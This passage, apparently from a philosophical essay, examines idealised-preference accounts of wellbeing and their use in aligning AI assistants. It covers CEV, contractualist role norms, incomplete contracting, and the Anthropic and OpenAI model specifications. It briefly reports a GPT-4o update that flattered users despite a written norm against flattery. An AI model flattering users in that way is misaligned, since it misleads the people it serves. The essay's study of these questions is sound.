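- She lives each life without any memory of the other, and gets all her memories back at the end. But the nun may have thought the law was vanity, and the lawyer may have thought the convent was a waste. Marta-Plus has to settle their disagreement from a standpoint that belongs to neither.

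Defenders mostly reply that this sets too high a standard for the adviser. Gwern points out that the argument requires an adviser who never errs, and that no moral theory could meet that requirement. The summary also describes two theses from 2006. Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives in pairs, much as people compare flavours of ice cream, and accepts a rough ranking. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to live the lives, since knowing facts about them could be enough to evaluate them. A commenter adds that some comparisons are easy, such as ranking a day with a good book above a day of being beaten up by baboons.

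These replies make the account work for most of what people ask an assistant, but they don't help much in Marta's case. A rough ranking is enough when one life is far better than the other. If the nun and the lawyer disagree about two good lives, more accurate memories won't show which of them is right. Another commenter suggests calling two lives incomparable when some well-informed versions of a person recommend one and some recommend the other. This is sensible, but it gives the AI an incomplete ranking.

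Rosati (1995) also questions the adviser's authority in theories like Railton's, which she calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Learning about all her possible lives would change Marta-Plus so much that Marta might reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should matter to her. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. She also objects that the account identifies people with their present motives, so it can't properly help Marta decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motives. If Marta is impatient but admires patience, her adviser can consider that. This reply seems right for ideals Marta already has, but not for any Marta-Plus picked up while learning about other lives.

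Sobel even suggests that an adviser who knew so much might find her ordinary self pathetic and wish her dead. Gwern dismisses this as attributing human feelings to an ideal. But the adviser is supposed to be Marta herself with more knowledge, so excluding human feelings seems to require another condition.

### The order in which people learn things

The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they come to mind, for example in words or in pictures. There may then be no single answer to what Marta would want if she knew everything. The order in which she learned the facts could matter too. Suppose she rates the convent and the law each at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each new experience of the law moves her rating of it halfway towards the impression that experience gives. A week in a dull office gives an impression of 0.2, and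 a great trial gives one of 0.8.

| Order | Rating after the first experience | Rating after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Office, then trial | 0.35 | 0.575 |
| Trial, then office | 0.65 | 0.425 |

She ends up with the same information either way, but prefers the law in one case and the convent in the other.

Railton anticipated the problem and argued that we often know how someone's desires would change after learning one more fact, so we might work out what the fully informed person would want by adding facts one at a time. This works only if the order of the facts doesn't affect the result, which he admitted was "a big 'if'". He also observed that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well, so a complete set of beliefs might determine a person's desires.

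A defender could require an adviser who doesn't give the latest impression extra weight. This is a standard requirement for beliefs, because the same evidence should support the same conclusion regardless of order. But no comparable rule determines how much a dull office and a great trial should each affect what Marta wants. If they count equally, her rating of the law returns to its original 0.5.

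### Extending the idea to humanity

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to the design of a superintelligent AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend wouldn't simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his volition.

The proposed AI would work out what humanity would wish if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong with the extrapolation:

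- Spread: Fred's future wishes are unpredictable, perhaps because they depend on chance.
- Muddle: Fred contradicts himself. He doesn't want a banana if he gets one, and is indignant if he doesn't.
- Distance: it would be hard to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred, who might not understand it at all.

The AI would need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to steer them away from one. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely. In the same essay, he revised parts of the scheme, including the rules about how much agreement the AI needs, because he worried that they would make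 later improvements too hard.

Informed people may still disagree. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether every cell in a huge simulated grid would eventually switch off. Neither has made a factual mistake that the other could correct. They might come to want similar things after growing up together for long enough, or their interests might drift even further apart.

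Yudkowsky replies that the AI should leave options open where people's futures diverge. This is safer than forcing a choice, but some choices can't wait. Whether to build a dam affects everyone in the valley, and if the AI does nothing, they may have to live with the flooding or the drought.

He also says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement isn't a majority vote. Weighing preferences this way requires comparing them between people, which extrapolating each person's wishes would not do.

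Yudkowsky is much more cautious about friends extrapolating someone's wishes than about a superintelligent AI doing so. He thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily accept, because they are bad at it and too inclined to run other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. The same warning seems to apply to a chatbot that knows Fred only from a few conversations.

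### Who chooses the conditions?

Advocates of idealised preferences disagree about what to idealise. Murphy (1999) notes that Railton and the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick require full information, while Richard Brandt requires only established facts. Brandt tests desires through "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) summarises as criticising and correcting them as much as possible using facts and logic. Yudkowsky's idealisation also makes people more like the people they wish they were.

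The differences can determine what an AI should do. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it.

| Conditions | Fred's wish to kill Steve |
|---|---|
| Full information and effective reasoning about means (Railton) | May survive, if the hatred doesn't depend on a mistake |
| Criticism by established facts and logic (Brandt) | May fade, depending on Fred's psychology |
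| Growth into the person Fred wishes to be (Yudkowsky) | Disappears, because that person would not hate Steve |

Even if an AI knew exactly what Fred would want under each set of conditions, it would still have to choose which set to go by, and learning more about him wouldn't settle that choice.

Fred's own preferences can't determine which extrapolation procedure the AI starts with, because the AI needs a procedure to find out what he would prefer. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish it to, and he would let the result rewrite the procedure. But he concedes that the programmers have to choose the first one, and that different choices might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He acknowledges that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and he would accept any of these results as long as people ended up somewhere good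 to live. That condition is itself a judgement about which results are good.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why a theory should replace people's actual preferences with those of a fully informed adviser. People keep a watch's battery charged because they want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if an adviser's wishes make something good, it is unclear why the adviser has to be well informed. Information would matter if the wishes tracked what is good, but then goodness wouldn't consist in those wishes.

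Railton's partial answer is that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him and explain the adviser's wish. Lonnie-Plus's wish therefore indicates what is good for Lonnie rather than making it good. But the account still uses the adviser's wishes to pick out which facts matter. Dehydration counts against the milk because Lonnie, or a better-informed Lonnie, would mind being ill.

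Murphy would drop the idealised conditions. This works surprisingly well, because Fred already wants the box with the diamond and is only wrong about which box that is. Lonnie wants to feel better, and the village women may always have wanted to be healthy. An AI that knew these ends and the relevant facts could help without imagining an improved version of anyone. But an AI that only corrected such mistakes wouldn't know what to do about Fred's hatred or Marta's career. For those cases it would need ideal conditions, and choosing them is at least partly a value judgement that preference data can't supply.

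### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution when people are only learning what they want. But people also change by taking up a new way of life or by drifting, and their later preferences are not always better informed than their earlier ones. An AI would need another standard for helping a person through such a change.

Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people can be mistaken. Someone also has to decide whose conduct it should learn from, and whether to leave out fanatics. Gabriel suggested looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair, instead of trying to identify the true ones.

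Zhi-Xuan and colleagues narrow this down to the principles for a particular job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, whatever its passenger would prefer. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who would:

- recognise how little they know about a person's preferences, and not assume that what holds in one setting holds in another;
- accept that some choices are hard, and help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best;
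- respect the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let them develop without manipulation;
- take other people into account, for example by trying to calm an angry user who wants to hurt someone, and refusing to help with the harm.

They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When companies train chatbots on human comparisons, they often ask raters which answer is more truthful or less harmful, not which one they would enjoy more, so the raters' choices are evidence about a standard. A rater can judge that refusing to write a threatening letter is better than writing it, even if he would like to send one.

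Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the standard should come from agreement among the people whom the system affects. They call their approach contractualist, after the moral theories that base principles on what people could agree to. If most users wanted a model to reproduce copyrighted stories, and developers counted each user's wish equally, the model would reproduce them. Under a contractualist approach, the copyright holders might get a veto, because they could reasonably reject a rule that let everyone else copy their work. When judging harm, developers could give more weight to the views of the people most likely to suffer it, who also tend to know more about it.

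This kind of agreement doesn't require people to negotiate each answer. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, researchers asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the principles that had broad support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow an AI to follow norms that people would accept if they negotiated. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. An AI that follows norms also needs much less information, because it only has to follow a limited set of constraints instead of inferring what everybody wants.

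### Instructions with gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield made a related argument in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), comparing the objective that designers give an AI to an employment contract. No contract covers everything, because the parties can't foresee every situation and writing them all down would cost too much. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room quickly, and a vase stands in its way. The robot will knock the vase over if going around takes longer. A human worker with the same instructions would go around, because they know what the employer would expect and what a court would read into the contract.

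Courts and customs fill the gaps in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability to work out unwritten terms. But a court hears both sides, and either can appeal the judgement, whereas an assistant fills the gaps alone in a few seconds, and often nobody checks what it decided.

The gap is harder to fill when the instruction would harm the person who gave it. Suppose Jonas has a pain in his shin and asks an assistant for a training plan to get him through a marathon three weeks away. He thinks the pain is a sore muscle, but it could be a stress fracture. An assistant that aims to fulfil his request writes the plan. One that follows an idealised Jonas has to guess what he would want if he knew everything about his leg. A good assistant in Zhi-Xuan's sense tells him what the pain might mean, urges him to have it examined, and doesn't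 help him train through the pain in the meantime.

Suppose a scan then shows a fracture, and Jonas wants to run anyway because it is the last race his father will live to see. He now has the relevant facts and a serious reason. The assistant shouldn't pretend the race is safe, but it could help him think about walking part of the course or meeting his father at the finish. Whether it should also write the training plan is less clear. The right answer might differ for a doctor, a coach and a general assistant, because people rely on them for different things.

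### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers now write down many of their norms. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what users want right now, their deeper goals, the unstated standards an answer should meet, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. Claude should not flatter people, encourage unhealthy dependence, or lecture them. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice. The company relies mainly on the model's judgement, but it adds a short list of things Claude must never do.

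Anthropic also uses an idealised preference within the role. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who only needs a working program may be happy never to learn how it works, but a student trying to learn programming probably wouldn't be.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules above the instructions of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above those of users. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI asked the assistant to point out when a request seemed to conflict with the user's broader goals. If the user still wanted to go ahead, the assistant was to comply unless a higher rule forbade it. OpenAI also told it not to act on its own initiative to benefit humanity. On this point OpenAI left less to the model's judgement than Anthropic later did.

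A model following either document would probably warn Jonas and then give him a good deal of freedom. But a written norm doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The February 2025 Model Spec already included a norm against flattering users, and two months later OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered them.

### Norms that conflict and norms that are wrong

Wang argues that replacing preferences with the norms of a role doesn't avoid hard choices, because the norms produce hard choices too. An assistant should be candid with Jonas, care about his health and respect his decision, but these norms don't determine how many times to warn him or whether to write the plan after the scan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to leave hard choices to the user, but Jonas can't decide for the assistant how far it should go in helping him.

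Wang seems to go too far in describing the proposal as blocked, since medical norms often permit several treatments and a doctor who chooses any of them has met the standard. An assistant's norms could likewise rule out lying to Jonas or mocking him, and permit several ways of helping. But the difficulty returns in training. Wang points out that developers who train a model on a written constitution still combine its principles into a reward, and so settle the trade-offs in advance. The model may then treat one permissible answer as the best.

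Established norms can also be wrong. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. An AI that had learned the role from doctors in 1961 would have learned to deceive cancer patients in the belief that this was good for them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that an AI should follow a profession's norms only if everyone affected could accept them, and many patients would have rejected the norm in question. This is a good reply, but it depends mostly on what people could agree to. An AI can learn existing norms by observing what people do and approve of, but it has to judge people's reasons to find out which norms they could reasonably accept.

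### What agreement rests on, and who takes part

People usually agree to norms because they want something, but what they agree to depends on what happens to them if talks fail as well as on their preferences. Suppose an AI company could earn $100 million a year from a model trained with the help of a group of writers, or $60 million by using their books without permission. If the two sides split the $40 million gain from cooperating equally, the writers get $20 million. If the law instead lets the writers refuse, and the company would earn nothing without them, an equal split gives them $50 million, even though everyone's preferences are the same as before.

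A fair agreement therefore needs a fair starting point, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. They favour a more demanding test, adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Developers should be able to justify a system's standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone then has to judge what is reasonable. If a writer objects to any use of her books, even for teaching blind children to read, we could know how strongly she feels and still not know whether her objection should succeed.

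Sometimes people won't agree at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this often matters little, because each side can use its own AI as long as it doesn't harm others. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system affects people who didn't choose it, and hope the parties will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. This is plausible for disasters that everyone wants to avoid, but less plausible when one side profits from the harm and the other has nothing to bargain with.

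In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. LaCroix borrows from economics the idea of a principal, someone on whose behalf an agent acts, and separates three sources of misalignment. The system's objective may be wrong, the people in charge may not be able to see what it is doing, or it may serve some people at the expense of others. Fixing one doesn't fix the others, so a system can work exactly as its owner intends, in full view of everyone, and still be misaligned for the people it affects.

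LaCroix's example is software that predicts where crimes will happen from records of past arrests. If the police arrested people in one neighbourhood more often than its crime rate justified, the software will send more officers there. A police department and its supplier might agree on norms for using the software and follow them. But the software's mistakes mostly harm the residents, who have the least power to correct them.

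For this reason LaCroix treats alignment as a problem of governance, in which institutions must settle who sets a system's objectives, who evaluates it, and how the people affected can challenge it. This approach identifies where the disagreement lies, but not how much each group's interests should count. A city could give the residents a vote on the software, but it would then have to decide whether people in the next neighbourhood, who might lose some of their own patrols, should also get one.
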